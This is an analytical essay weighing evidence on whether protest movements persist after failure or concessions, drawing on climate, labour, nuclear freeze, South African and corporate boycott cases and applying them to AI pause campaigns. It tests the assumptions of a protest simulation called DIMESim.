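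In the third study, Yip and colleagues ran an experiment with 377 American supporters of climate action, 86 per cent of whom had done something for the cause in the previous year. Some participants read that COP28, the United Nations climate summit of 2023, was a success because its final agreement was the first to acknowledge the need to move away from fossil fuels. Others read that it was a failure because the agreement contained no commitment to phase them out. Both accounts were accurate but attributed different goals to the campaign. Other participants read about the climate movement as a whole. They were told either that it was succeeding, because renewable energy was growing and becoming cheaper, or that it was failing, because emissions were still rising and governments were approving new oil and gas projects.

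| What participants read | Perceived failure, 0 to 100 | Increase in identification per point of autonomous motivation |
|---|---|---|
| The summit failed | 82 | 0.65 |
| The summit succeeded | 26 | 0.44 |
| The movement is failing | 62 | 0.41 |
| The movement is succeeding | 39 | 0.54 |

Changing the stated goal shifted perceived failure by 56 points, even though the agreement was the same. The texts about the whole movement shifted it by only 23 points. Yip and colleagues think people may judge a finished event more sharply than a struggle that is still undecided.

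Autonomous motivation was associated with stronger identification in all four groups, but the association was significantly stronger after the summit failed than after it succeeded. For the movement as a whole, the association did not differ significantly between success and failure. Yip and colleagues suggest that committed supporters can respond to one lost campaign by turning to the next, but have no such alternative when the movement itself is failing. That explanation is plausible but untested. A weakness of the experiment is that participants did not find the movement's goals any more abstract than the summit's, so the two kinds of text must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how final the outcome seemed.

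The following estimates are calculated from the coefficients published by Yip and colleagues, who do not report them. For a supporter in the middle of the motivation scale, reading that the summit had failed, rather than succeeded, lowers identification by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The drop is about one point for the least motivated supporters and falls to zero at a motivation of about six out of seven. Above that level, failure slightly strengthens identification. These estimates are rough, but they agree with the Chilean finding that bad news discourages sympathisers more than participants.

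If this pattern holds over a series of defeats, a movement would lose its casual supporters first and its most committed ones last, if at all. In DIMESim, however, no agent has a lasting commitment that protects it, and even the most devoted can become latent radicals. The simulation may therefore overestimate how many supporters a failing movement loses, and fail to reproduce the small core that studies of abeyance describe.

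### From intentions to years of activism

All three of Yip and colleagues' studies measured what people intended to do, as did the DIME experiments in the case of radical action. Someone can agree on a questionnaire to chain themselves to farming equipment without ever having to do it. People who say they will act do act more often than people who say they won't. But research on personal goals, cited by Yip and colleagues, suggests that people with controlled motives also intend to try harder after a setback, while only autonomous motives predict that they will. A survey taken just after a defeat could therefore count as energised many people who never turn up again.

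Repeated failure is a harder problem, because DIMESim does not let supporters' reactions change with experience. Real reactions might fade as people come to expect refusal, or build up until supporters cannot tolerate another defeat. They might also reverse, since a supporter who tries harder after each defeat will probably be exhausted by the tenth. The 2022 meta-analysis included simulations of repeated failure that produced tipping points towards radicalisation and weaker support for democracy. But these simulations also used reactions to a single failure, so they cannot confirm that people respond to the tenth failure as they did to the first.

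Whether people return to protest can also depend on who came with them the first time. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) gave randomly chosen university students in Hong Kong an indirect incentive to attend one anti-authoritarian march, and varied how many of their fellow students received it. The incentive made students more likely to attend later protests as well, but only if enough of the people around them had also received it. The experiment did not vary whether the march succeeded, so it provides little evidence about how supporters react to failure.

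In Carvacho and colleagues' second experiment, taking part had the opposite effect. People assigned to act for the invented organisation were less willing to take part in future, perhaps partly because it could hardly offer them the friendships of a real movement. People with a history of protest, however, were more willing. Thomas and colleagues themselves cite a 2023 study of sustained protest by Cohen-Eick and colleagues to support the point that people's reasons for acting once may differ from their reasons for continuing.

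DIMESim does not model how other people's attendance affects an agent's own, so an agent is no more likely to stop protesting just because all its friends have stopped.

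## Contesting a failure

The third premise is that real movements can contest failure, and that doing so keeps them going. Activists talk and write about their defeats, so it is fairly easy to check whether they contest them. It is harder to check whether this keeps a movement going, because the people who find some success in a defeat may be the ones who would have stayed anyway.

### What contesting means

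Supporters contest a failure when they accept that the authority refused the demand but still count the protest as a success because it achieved something else. Thomas and colleagues give the example of an activist who might say, "our action did not effect policy change but we built an oppositional movement". In their other example, supporters conclude together that they changed nothing but stood up for their values.

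Contesting a failure is easy to confuse with four other reactions. People who deny the facts dispute the refusal itself, for example by insisting that a voluntary pledge is binding. People who change the goal replace the refused demand with one that the authority has met or might meet. The experiment with two accounts of the same climate summit showed how much the choice of goal can alter people's judgement. People who contest a failure keep the original demand, though campaigners who dwell on side benefits for years may gradually forget it.

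People who blame an opponent admit the failure but attribute it to someone else's actions. In The Commons' *How healthy campaigns respond in the face of bad news*, a collection of cases for campaigners, Jojo McVeagh says of a lost campaign in New Zealand that "it's the government and corporations that failed us". Others postpone the verdict because they think it is too early to judge. The same collection describes a 2016 meeting of immigrants in the United States, days after a split Supreme Court had blocked a presidential order to protect some undocumented people. Several called the ruling a small loss and were confident they would eventually win.

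DIMESim reduces all of these to whether an agent sees a failure or a success. A supporter who blames the police for a defeat, or who is waiting for next year, must therefore count as either fully accepting the failure or having won. A conventional agent who re-frames a failure also loses as much energy and moral conviction as one whose demand is granted. A real activist who is proud of having stood up for her values has probably not calmed down that much.

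Re-framing also stays equally effective in the simulation, no matter how often it is used. Real supporters may believe once or twice that they lost the vote but built a movement, then stop believing it when they notice that the movement isn't growing.

### Unions after defeat

Voss (1996), in *The collapse of a social movement*, complained that scholars avoid discussing failure, although more than half the organisations in a representative sample of American movements had failed partly or completely. She studied the Knights of Labor, an American union that took in less-skilled workers as well as craftsmen. During a wave of strikes in 1886, employers first made concessions and then, according to *Positive feedback in collective mobilization*, counterattacked and crushed workplace organisation. By the end of the year the Knights had lost their credibility and split into factions.

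Until then, the American labour movement had developed much like those of England and France. Voss attributes what happened next partly to the Knights' lack of a "fortifying myth", which de Moor and Wahlström (2019), in *Narrating political opportunities*, describe as a story that makes activists less likely to despair or blame themselves after a setback. It is far from clear that such a story would have saved the Knights. Voss also argues that they lost because employers were so strongly organised, and the Canadian Museum of History adds that quarrels over whether to rely on elections, strikes or arbitration paralysed the union. A worker whose branch had closed and whose employer sacked union members had good reason to leave, however he interpreted the defeat.

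Karen Beckwith (2015) used examples from labour organising to distinguish five stories that activists tell about a defeat. Eschle (2018), in *Troubling Stories of the End of Occupy*, summarises them:

- Learning opportunity: we made mistakes and will do things differently next time.
- Defiant survival: we suffered a setback but will carry on.
- Good fight: we lost politically but won morally.
- Cheating: our opponents did not play fair.
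- Betrayal: people on our own side let us down.

Beckwith thinks that a story of cheating makes it hard to mobilise again, and that a story of betrayal more or less ends a movement. Only in the good fight story have activists clearly reinterpreted a failure as a success. Activists who tell the learning story accept that they failed, so DIMESim would treat them like anyone else who had accepted defeat, even though they are already planning to return.

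Beckwith's later chapter, *All is not lost* (2016), follows activists, mainly women, in the communities around Parkside Colliery, an English coal mine. They campaigned against pit closures during the miners' strike of 1984–85, which the miners lost, and did so again later. People can therefore mobilise again after a severe defeat, but these activists also had a fresh reason to protest because of a new threat of closure.

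In *Smart management of defeat*, Wiklund applies Beckwith's scheme to Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power. Opponents said afterwards that politicians had deceived them. Wiklund, writing as one of them, thinks almost no anti-nuclear movement remains because they were ashamed of having been fooled. But every option on the ballot promised to phase out nuclear power eventually, so some opponents may have stopped campaigning because they thought they had won much of what they wanted.

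Sometimes a story of failure is an account of why people left. Eschle interviewed nine people, all feminists or allies of feminists, about the Occupy protest camps in Scotland in 2011. Most described the Glasgow camp as a tragedy, with a gang rape in its second week as the turning point. One woman had warned that something like it would happen, and recalled that other campers told her not to be ridiculous. People who went through this had reason enough to leave without a discouraging narrative.

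The story of a failure can also change because circumstances change. After steelworkers lost the Homestead strike of 1892 in Pennsylvania, the mill stayed non-union for more than four decades. *Only in Exceptional Cases* quotes the organiser William Foster, who wrote in 1919 that pessimism hung "like a mill-stone" about the movement's neck. In the 1930s, organisers trying to unionise the industry revived the memory of the strike. By then federal law protected the right to organise, which made a more hopeful reading of 1892 easier to believe.

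### The summit that was the last chance

Climate campaigners provide the best-documented case. De Moor and Wahlström followed the coalitions that prepared protests for the 2015 UN climate summit in Paris, attending 31 meetings and conducting 31 interviews. Organisers repeatedly brought up the 2009 Copenhagen summit, which the movement had presented as the last chance to save the planet. When governments failed to agree on a strong treaty there, many activists gave up. One organiser recalled that it was impossible to mobilise people on a massive scale for some years afterwards.

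Avaaz, an online campaigning organisation, disputed that the same summit had failed. One of its organisers said that leaders had offered a hundred billion dollars, and that Avaaz's membership and donations grew strongly afterwards. But the growth may have enabled its staff to give a positive account of the summit, rather than resulted from that account. An online organisation also asks less of its members than a group that blockades power stations, so disappointed members have less reason to leave.

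Most of the other groups adopted the unfavourable reading, and "Copenhagen" became a one-word warning in meetings. Anyone who questioned that reading risked looking naive. In DIMESim, only favourable readings can spread. If pessimism can also spread, more discussion among supporters could speed up a movement's decline.

The Paris organisers planned for disappointment by keeping expectations low, scheduling protests for the end of the summit so that they would have "the last word", and describing the campaign as the start of a longer struggle. One participant said afterwards that the summit's result had mattered much less to the movement this time. How campaigners describe an event beforehand therefore seems to affect how easily supporters can contest a failure afterwards. The evidence about Copenhagen in 2009 is weaker, because de Moor and Wahlström began their research five years later and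 heard about that summit from people who were using it to argue for a strategy.

### Activists who seldom win

Rachel Einwohner (2002) studied how animal rights activists maintain their belief that protest can make a difference, and called their methods fortifying strategies. *The Efficacy Of Protest* compares four campaigns by an animal rights group in Seattle, against hunting, circuses, animal experiments and the fur trade. The campaigns achieved different amounts despite similar tactics, organisation and political conditions. Having several campaigns probably helps activists maintain their belief, because they can set a gain on one issue against a loss on another, which is harder for people with a single demand. But studies of current activists cannot establish whether those who dropped out had used the same strategies.

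The Plowshares movement has achieved even less. Its members are Christian pacifists who have damaged nuclear warheads and other military property since the early 1980s and gone to prison for it. One member, Susan Crane, was about 80 when a German court sentenced her to jail in 2024, after decades of civil disobedience. Sharon Nepstad (2004) attributed such persistence largely to the activists' community, which renews their beliefs and supports them through prison terms. Many of them also believe that God asks them to be faithful, not effective. They hardly need to contest a failure, because they never judged their actions by the government's response. Few people have such beliefs or such a community, so a mass campaign could not easily copy the movement.

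Other activists stay involved while admitting that they failed. Musallam, in *'Failure in the air'*, describes Lebanese activists whose long-term initiatives had collapsed. Telling each other about earlier political experiences, including failures, helped them keep seeing one another as activists. Here too, it is hard to separate the effect of the stories from the effect of the company in which people told them.

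### Whether the story makes people stay

Testing whether a hopeful reading causes persistence requires changing the reading and nothing else. The Chilean experiment with a fake report on the student movement comes close. Carvacho and colleagues changed what students believed. On a five-point scale, those who read about success rated the movement's success at 3.8, against 2.7 for those who read about failure. Their belief that the movement could achieve its goals also rose, from 3.7 to 4.1. But their willingness to take conventional action was 6.3 out of 9 after reading about success and 6.1 after reading about failure, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

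This average combines opposite reactions, since failure made active students more willing to act and sympathisers less willing. Telling people that the movement is succeeding might therefore keep some sympathisers involved but lead activists to do less, if they believe it. The evidence for this pattern is reasonably good for radical action but weak for conventional action. Reading one report from outsiders, as the students did, is also quite different from hearing a hopeful account from friends over several years.

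Real movements do contest failure, but the evidence that this keeps them going comes mostly from cases where a hopeful story accompanied close friendships, money or a new reason to protest. Avaaz is the best evidence that contesting failure can work beyond the most committed supporters, because its membership was too large to consist only of devoted activists. A hopeful reading probably slows a movement's losses, but DIMESim gives it the same effect as a real concession, which is too strong.

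### After the next model release

Pause campaigners already have fortifying stories. Irreplaceable says on its walkout page that experts called the nuclear freeze naive, but that Washington and Moscow "stepped back from the brink" after the 1982 march in New York. The superpowers never agreed to the freeze the marchers demanded, though in 1987 they signed a treaty to scrap a whole class of missiles. Irreplaceable thus counts a later, partial result as a victory, much as supporters do when they contest a failure.

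The page also quotes industry leaders, including Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that "we must slow the pace" of improvement. Campaigners can take this as a sign that they are winning the argument. But further down, Irreplaceable accuses the companies of "racing ahead anyway".

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI's British branch, recalled in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that its first protest in 2023 had two people. In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning about extinction, tens of thousands signed up within days, and Miller said that "suddenly the message clicks."

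When a company releases a stronger model, supporters could therefore still believe that they are succeeding. At least four readings are open to them:

| Reading | What would support it | Why supporters might doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Our membership grew | A count of people who turn up as well as sign up | New members may have joined because of the news |
| Public opinion moved | Polls that repeat the same question | Agreement in a poll does not stop a release |
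| We won a rule | A law or binding agreement in force | The company released the model despite the rule |
| We gained time | Evidence that the company had planned an earlier release | Outsiders rarely see release plans |

Miller's account gives some support to the first two. But the surge followed Coxon's warning and reports of AI agents hacking companies, so it cannot all be attributed to the campaign. Rapid growth also brings in many loosely attached people, who are the most easily discouraged by bad news.

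Other features of these campaigns make failure harder to contest. If a group demands a freeze by the end of the year, its supporters know when to judge it. Irreplaceable demands a freeze "now", so there is no deadline to miss, but companies refuse the demand every day they continue. Miller asks them "not to develop the next generation of AI", and each new generation is a public refusal, since supporters can try the model on their phones the day it comes out.

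Talk of a point of no return is riskier still, because if AI above some level of ability would permanently escape human control, campaigners who fail to prevent it cannot win later. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who put her degree on hold because she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. She also believes there is still time to change course, so she can postpone judging the campaign, but not for long. Campaigners have a little more room than this suggests, because there is no agreed way to recognise the threshold, and after a release they can say it has not yet been crossed.

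When organisers word a demand, they therefore partly decide how hard a failure will be to contest, and they face a trade-off. Talk of a last chance brought huge crowds to the Copenhagen protests, but then left many of those people with no reason to continue.

### Learning from defeat

A movement that can reframe every defeat may never discover that its strategy isn't working. De Moor and Wahlström saw signs of a similar problem in Paris. By leaving the campaign without a clear end, the organisers lost a chance to reflect on it, and their reliance on the Copenhagen story led them to overlook new political openings. According to Beckwith, stories of cheating do similar harm because they hide activists' own mistakes. For someone who fears extinction within a few years, the problem could be very serious, since activists who feel successful may spend their remaining time on tactics that do not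 work. DIMESim does not model this problem, because its protesters cannot influence the authority and so have nothing to learn.

Interim goals can be real achievements even when a campaign fails. Clayton Thomas-Muller and other Indigenous campaigners tried to stop Keystone I, a 1,853-mile oil pipeline through Canada and the United States, but it opened in 2010. "We lost that campaign," he says in The Commons' account. But the campaigners had united communities along the route and learned to attract media attention, which helped them fight the next pipeline, Keystone XL. Funders who had told them that pipeline campaigns never win then began to support them.

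In *Surviving the Ups and Downs of Social Movements*, Engler and Engler describe how the Clamshell Alliance underestimated what it had achieved. In 1977 police arrested 1,414 people when the group occupied the site of a nuclear plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, and hundreds of similar groups formed around the country. Yet 45 of the Alliance's organisers arrived in despair at a meeting the following February because construction was continuing. Bill Moyer, an activist trainer, told them they were making progress because the public was turning against nuclear power. American utilities did later stop ordering new reactors, although rising costs and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also contributed.

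Moyer measured progress by public support, and by that measure a movement that alienates potential supporters is right to think it is failing. Engler and Engler warn that reassurance is no substitute for analysis, and that some movements do fail. A measure like Moyer's is much more convincing if campaigners choose it before they know the result. A pause group could announce in January that by June it wants a parliamentary hearing and a five-point rise in support for a pause. If it gets both, those gains still count even if a new model is released in May. If it gets neither and then redefines success as the friendships its members made, they have good reason to ask for a new strategy.

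## Whether concessions from governments prolong protest

The fourth premise is that responsive authorities prolong movements. The opposite would be true if concessions usually led people to stop protesting. Most research on the question concerns protest against governments, and it offers some evidence that concessions prolong protest and some that they end it.

### Five steps of response

A government can give protesters a hearing, put their issue on its agenda, pass a law, enforce it, and bring about the change they wanted, or it can stop after any of these steps. Eisinger (1972), in *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities*, collected newspaper reports of 120 protests against local governments. Officials met or spoke to the protesters in 58 per cent of cases, but made concessions in only 15 per cent.

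Anyone applying DIMESim has to decide which step counts as a success. These governments signalled failure about 40 per cent of the time if a hearing is enough, and about 85 per cent of the time if only a concession will do. In the simulation, when supporters find failure hard to contest, latent radicals take over once authorities signal failure about 55 per cent of the time. The same governments could therefore be friendly or harsh authorities, depending on the definition of success. Thomas and colleagues describe success as the authority engaging with the movement, which suggests that a hearing would count, though many protesters would disagree.

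Even an enforced law may not bring the change campaigners wanted. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 followed a large international movement against nuclear testing. But Meyer points out in *How to Save the World* that the number of tests then rose, although they no longer took place in the atmosphere. The treaty achieved a great deal for people who feared fallout but very little for those who wanted to end the arms race.

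Researchers also study different steps, which makes their results hard to compare. Kolb's *Protest and Opportunities* describes two studies of whether civil rights protest influenced American law on equal employment. One counted the sponsors of bills and found no effect of protest. The other measured how comprehensive the bills were and found a strong effect.

The sociologist William Gamson, who studied 53 American protest groups, separated what a group gains from whether the authorities accept it as a participant in decisions. Suh (2012), in *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond*, explains his two mixed outcomes, pre-emption and co-optation. With full response and collapse they make four, and the scheme fits movements in other countries and periods:

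- Full response means acceptance and gains. The African National Congress (ANC) fought apartheid and then governed South Africa under a constitution that abolished legal racial exclusion.
- Pre-emption means gains without acceptance. The Townsend movement failed to get its pension plan through Congress, but the Roosevelt government responded to its cause with the Social Security Act of 1935.
- Co-optation means acceptance with few or no gains. Activists from the South African township of Bekkersdal shared a press conference with officials in 2014, and their neighbours got little more than a sewer project.
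- Collapse means neither. Opponents of the 2003 invasion of Iraq had no part in the decision and could not prevent it.

Gamson's scheme shows why a single measure of success is too crude. Pre-emption removes a reason to protest, but the organisers remain outsiders and are free to find another. Co-optation gives the organisers something else to do while the grievance remains. The scheme does not show which outcome makes protest last, partly because Gamson treated a group's challenge as over once its main opponents accepted it.

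### Encouragement, satisfaction and absorption

Some scholars expect concessions to encourage more protest. According to Suh, the sociologist Doug McAdam argues that success strengthens participants' sense that collective action works, which prompts them to mobilise again. Eisinger similarly argues that people who never win anything will eventually stop protesting. He cites surveys in which frequent protesters were more likely than others to believe that protest works, but that belief may be a result of their activism as well as a cause. The Chilean experiment with a fake report on the student movement gives this view less support, since news of success barely changed students' willingness to act.

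Others expect concessions to end protest, either by giving supporters enough of what they wanted or by drawing them into a party, a committee or a government job. Supporters drawn in this way may be as dissatisfied as before, but they now put their effort into the new role. Meyer and Laschever, in *Social Movements and the Institutionalization of Dissent in America*, list five channels through which institutions absorb movements: individuals, ideas, laws, new public bodies and formal recognition of organisations. Meyer (1993), in *Institutionalizing Dissent*, argues that American institutions are particularly good at absorbing movements because they give dissidents easy access, which divides them and dissipates their protest.

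### Eisinger's curve

Eisinger argued in a 1973 journal article that protest is most common where government is neither closed nor fully open. Protest seems futile or dangerous in a closed system, and people in a fully open one can get what they need without it. In between, people can see that government is open to pressure but find change intolerably slow.

To test this, Eisinger drew a random sample of cities with between 100,000 and one million inhabitants and read the newspapers of 43 of them for May to October 1968. Milwaukee had 11 protests, while five cities had none. Among cities with an elected mayor, who has to please voters, 65 per cent had at least three protests, compared with 31 per cent of cities run by an appointed manager. Black residents protested more where their share of council seats was closer to their share of the population. Elected mayors and closer representation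 are both signs of openness, but protest was also more common where fewer people worked as managers, proprietors or officials, which Eisinger took to mean that a small group held the skills needed for power. Cities with the most protest combined an elected mayor with citywide council elections, which make it harder for minorities to win seats.

The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that protest simply increases as government becomes more closed. It is much weaker for the claim that protest disappears when government is very responsive. Eisinger doubted that any American city was that responsive, so he could hardly observe the effect. His correlations were also modest, with mayoral government accounting for only 12 per cent of the variation in the number of protests. Arce and Rice, in *Protest and Democracy*, cite later research which found that favourable political conditions are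 not necessary for protest and matter less in democracies than elsewhere.

A more serious problem for premise 4 is that Eisinger measured how often people protested, not how long they kept it up. A city with ten one-day protests by ten different groups would rank near the top without a single sustained movement. He did calculate an average intensity score from each protest's size, length and number of sites, but mayoral government correlated at only 0.14 with intensity, compared with 0.35 for the number of protests.

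In the DIMESim simulation, Thomas and colleagues found that active conventional protesters were most numerous when failure was moderately frequent and moderately hard to contest. When failure was rare and easy to contest, inactive conventional supporters became the most common type. The simulation is therefore closer to Eisinger's curve than to the claim that more responsiveness means more protest.

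### Cycles of protest

Governments also become more or less open while a protest is under way, often because of it. The political scientist Sidney Tarrow describes protest cycles, in which conflict spreads across a society and then subsides. Paret's *The Persistent Protest Cycle* summarises the three processes that usually end a cycle: authorities satisfy some demands, activists move into ordinary politics, and the remaining participants grow tired and quarrel.

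In Tarrow's account, partial concessions split moderates from radicals. Moderates accept what the government offers and turn to lobbying or elections. Radicals think the offer is inadequate and carry on, sometimes with more violent methods, which drive away more moderates. A concession can thus shorten most people's participation while making a few more militant. DIMESim cannot produce this split because all its agents accept a success signal, whatever tactics they use.

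### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze is a hard case for premise 4 because it declined even though the government responded to it in several ways. The campaign had broad support. An estimated one million people marched in New York in June 1982, and 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings endorsed the freeze, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. That autumn, nine states and the District of Columbia voted on it, and it lost only in Arizona (Ranney 1983). Including ballots in dozens of cities, Nuclear Watch New Mexico puts the total at about 18 million votes, with 60 per cent in favour. Ranney added that the issue did not arouse unusually high interest among voters, so much of this support may have been shallow.

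In December 1982 Congress refused President Reagan's request for the immediate manufacture of the MX, a new nuclear missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, wrote that no modern president had lost such a vote on an important weapon. The administration had early on spoken of being able to "prevail" in a nuclear war, but Reagan later called such a war unwinnable, and arms control talks resumed. Meyer attributes both changes to pressure from the freeze movement.

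| Step | What the freeze campaign obtained |
|---|---|
| Hearing | Debates and votes in Congress |
| Agenda | Arms control talks and a softer presidential tone |
| Law | A weakened freeze resolution in the House and a delay to MX funding |
| Enforcement | Nothing, as no binding freeze existed |
| The change itself | No halt; military spending rose and NATO placed new nuclear weapons in Europe |

Meyer thinks these responses made it harder to keep people mobilised, and he rejects the idea that people had simply grown tired. In his view, protest declines when institutions appear able to manage a problem, whether or not they solve it, because a huge march then seems less necessary. If he is right, even gestures can reduce protest, which weakens premise 4 more than if only real gains did.

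The timing only partly supports him. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* describes the New York march as the peak of protest, followed by a steady decline. If so, the decline began before Congress delayed the MX missile, so that concession cannot have started it. But the organisers had timed the march to coincide with a United Nations session on disarmament, and almost any month would have looked quiet afterwards.

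There are other explanations too. In 1980 Randall Forsberg and a fellow activist drew up a plan that began with endorsements from peace groups and ended, by 1984, with electoral politics. Campaigners who moved from street protest to politics in Washington were partly following their own strategy. In March 1983 Reagan also announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to build defences against missiles. It offered frightened voters another way to feel safe, though it was not a concession.

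Governments also tend to concede when a movement is at its largest, and participation would probably fall from that point anyway. Measuring the effect of concessions would require comparing movements that won them with similar movements that won none. McAdam complains in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?* that researchers usually pick major movements to study. When he and Hilary Boudet examined 20 American communities facing risky energy projects, only one produced an opposition movement, and it was short-lived.

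DIMESim's friendly scenario seems at first to fit the end of the freeze, because its many inactive but sympathetic supporters resemble the people Meyer describes, who still wanted arms control but no longer felt an urgent need to march.

The fit depends, however, on counting a softer tone and a delayed missile as successes. The government kept refusing the campaign's actual demand, and if that counts as failure, the simulation would predict a mass of latent radicals unless supporters could contest the refusal. Surveys of former marchers would help show which description is right, and would be needed to settle it. Nearly half the supporters in the friendly scenario also stay active indefinitely, but turnout for the freeze kept falling. Many of those who voted for the freeze had probably never protested, whereas DIMESim's agents all start as protesters. The simulation's inactive group may also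 be large because of how the program handles ties. The freeze therefore resembles the simulated outcome but is weak evidence for the process that produces it in the simulation.

### Local concessions in South Africa

Protest in South Africa has lasted much longer under a partly responsive government. Between 2009 and 2017 the media reported more than 3,000 local protests over public services, nearly one a day, and police records suggest at least four times as many. Paret studied Bekkersdal, a township of 47,000 people outside Johannesburg, through repeated visits and 43 interviews.

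In late 2013 the municipality raised the fee for a grave from 270 to 1,960 rand. Residents burned tyres, barricaded roads and vandalised municipal buildings. They soon also complained about sewage, rubbish collection and unemployment. After meeting the ruling ANC and its allies, activists agreed to quell the protests. The following June, they appeared beside provincial officials at a press conference, where one of them said the community would "not necessarily have reason to protest anymore".

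The most visible result was the sewer project, on which some activists got jobs or subcontracts. Residents complained that the leaders no longer held regular meetings, and rumours of bribery spread, though Paret found little evidence for them. By 2017 a young activist described the organisation as dead. The response had ended protest in Bekkersdal by absorbing its leaders, but many residents were still dissatisfied.

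Paret argues that the same response probably encouraged protest elsewhere. People in other townships could see that Bekkersdal had won officials' attention and a new sewer, while they had received nothing. He contrasts this local concession with the national one made to the student movement of 2015, which demanded lower university fees across the country. President Jacob Zuma cancelled the next year's fee increases for all students, and the movement stalled after 2016.

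This explanation is plausible, but Paret does not trace any later protest to Bekkersdal's example. Other townships were also poor and badly served, and might have protested anyway. The national wave of protest also lasted longer than the movement in Bekkersdal, which was transient. Such a wave can continue for years if new towns join as others stop protesting. DIMESim has no equivalent of this, because its authority sends everyone the same signal and no new protesters can join.

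### When a response keeps protest going

Premise 4 holds only in a narrower form. A government's response can prolong protest if it convinces people that pressure works but leaves much of the demand unmet, and if the organisers do not give up protest for a role in official politics. A hearing, or a gain that reaches only some of the people who want it, may be enough. A broad concession, or a credible promise that officials are handling the problem, is more likely to reduce turnout.

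The evidence that broad government responses reduce protest is somewhat stronger than the evidence that small ones sustain it. Protest declined around the time of a national response in both the freeze and student movements, although other causes may have contributed. The evidence that small responses encourage protest relies more on people's beliefs about protest and on Paret's inference about other townships. Eisinger's curve is compatible with both effects but cannot show that either one changes how long a movement lasts.

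A forecaster needs to know which step a government has taken, how many supporters benefit, and what the organisers do next. A fall in turnout after a concession is poor evidence that people have abandoned the cause. The nuclear freeze campaign won most of its ballot measures five months after the New York march, when street protest was already declining.

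## When the target is several companies

Campaigners who ask a government for a law get one answer, even if it is hard to interpret, but if they ask five companies to stop training more capable models, they may get five different answers. Premise 5 is that supporters can still react to the companies as they would to the single authority in DIMESim. Whether this holds depends on how the companies respond to protest and how supporters combine those responses.

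### What a company can concede

A government can bind everyone in its territory, including companies that took no part in the dispute, and it can grant rights that people can enforce in court. A company can bind only itself and, through contracts, the firms it deals with. If it stops making a product, its rivals can carry on and may take its customers. Voters in a democracy can replace their government, but the public cannot vote out a company's managers, and a new chief executive can usually withdraw a voluntary promise.

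Companies are also harder to approach. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, points out that they leave decisions to a few senior managers and give outsiders fewer regular ways to be heard than states do. Campaigners therefore often put pressure on a company through the people it depends on. Customers can stop buying from it and investors can sell its shares. Bad publicity can also hurt staff morale and recruitment and draw the attention of public authorities, according to Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?*

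A company's own staff can have considerable influence. In March 2018 the public learned that Google was helping the US Department of Defense identify people and objects in drone video. About 3,000 employees signed an open letter against the work, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Charlie Harrison describes the episode in *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* (2023), an essay on what AI campaigners can learn from European opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops. The employees won, but Google could not stop other companies from doing the work.

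*The Targets of Social Movements* (2004) uses data on 4,654 protest events to examine researchers' long-held assumption that most social movements target the state. *Confronting the State, the Corporation, and the Academy*, by Walker, Martin and McCarthy (2008), compares the tactics protesters use against states, companies and educational institutions, based on protests reported in the New York Times between 1960 and 1990. They found that tactics depend partly on the target's weaknesses and on its ability to repress protest, make it easier or turn it into a routine.

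Their study affects how to interpret a change of tactics, though it doesn't cover how long movements last or whether they win. A pause campaign that petitions a parliament and blocks a company's entrance in the same week may simply be choosing a tactic to suit each target. In DIMESim, by contrast, a change of tactics never depends on the target.

### Which companies give way

King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, studied boycotts of American companies that major newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, especially if their reputations had recently declined. A recent fall in sales made no significant difference, according to a summary in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. The companies were apparently more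 worried about their image than their immediate income.

Sources disagree on how often companies concede. According to the summary that NewsOne quotes, 53 of 144 companies (37 per cent) conceded. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) gives about 25 per cent for King's later study, which covered 133 boycotts of 177 companies over the same years. Both figures probably overstate the average boycott's chances, because the samples left out boycotts that no major newspaper reported.

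They are an even worse guide to the chances of a pause, because many boycotters ask for much less. In 2001 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called a boycott of Toyota over an advertisement that he said reinforced racial stereotypes. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and promised to spend 35 per cent more with minority-owned businesses. A car maker loses almost nothing by dropping an advertisement compared with what a frontier developer would lose by not training its next model.

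In a later study, King found that a company's share price fell by half a per cent on average after the announcement of a boycott, and by 0.7 per cent for each further day of national coverage. Boycotts of companies with the best reputations attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of unranked ones. King therefore thinks that an admired company does better to concede early. If admired companies take this advice, campaigners who target the most famous developer may win a quick concession from it while its less famous rivals carry on as before.

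Companies can also respond without conceding anything. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) examined 221 boycotts and found that the targeted companies publicised their commitment to accepted values more than before. In 1990, for example, a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television programmes it considered indecent. After two months the company bought newspaper advertisements defending its support for "traditional American values on television". King treats this as image management, but some boycotters may well have thought they had won. Even with only one company, it is unclear which signal a DIMESim authority would have sent.

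Neither of King's boycott studies tracks what protesters did after the company responded. The studies can help a forecaster estimate how often companies will concede, but they provide no evidence that concessions keep people active.

### How companies change under pressure

McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, asked whether companies that activists challenge become more open to later challenges. They followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009 and recorded 210 boycotts, 22.4 per cent of which ended in a concession. They measured openness using shareholder proposals. Anyone who had held $2,000 of a company's shares for a year could submit a proposal on a social issue for the annual meeting.

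Such proposals almost never win a majority, and the result rarely binds the directors anyway. But companies have to respond to them in one of three ways that outsiders can observe. A company can agree to the proposal, in which case the shareholder withdraws it. It can let shareholders vote, or it can ask the financial regulator for permission to exclude the proposal. If a company receives V proposals in a year, agrees to P and tries to exclude N, its receptivity is

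P(P − N)/V² if P is at least N, and N(P − N)/V² otherwise.

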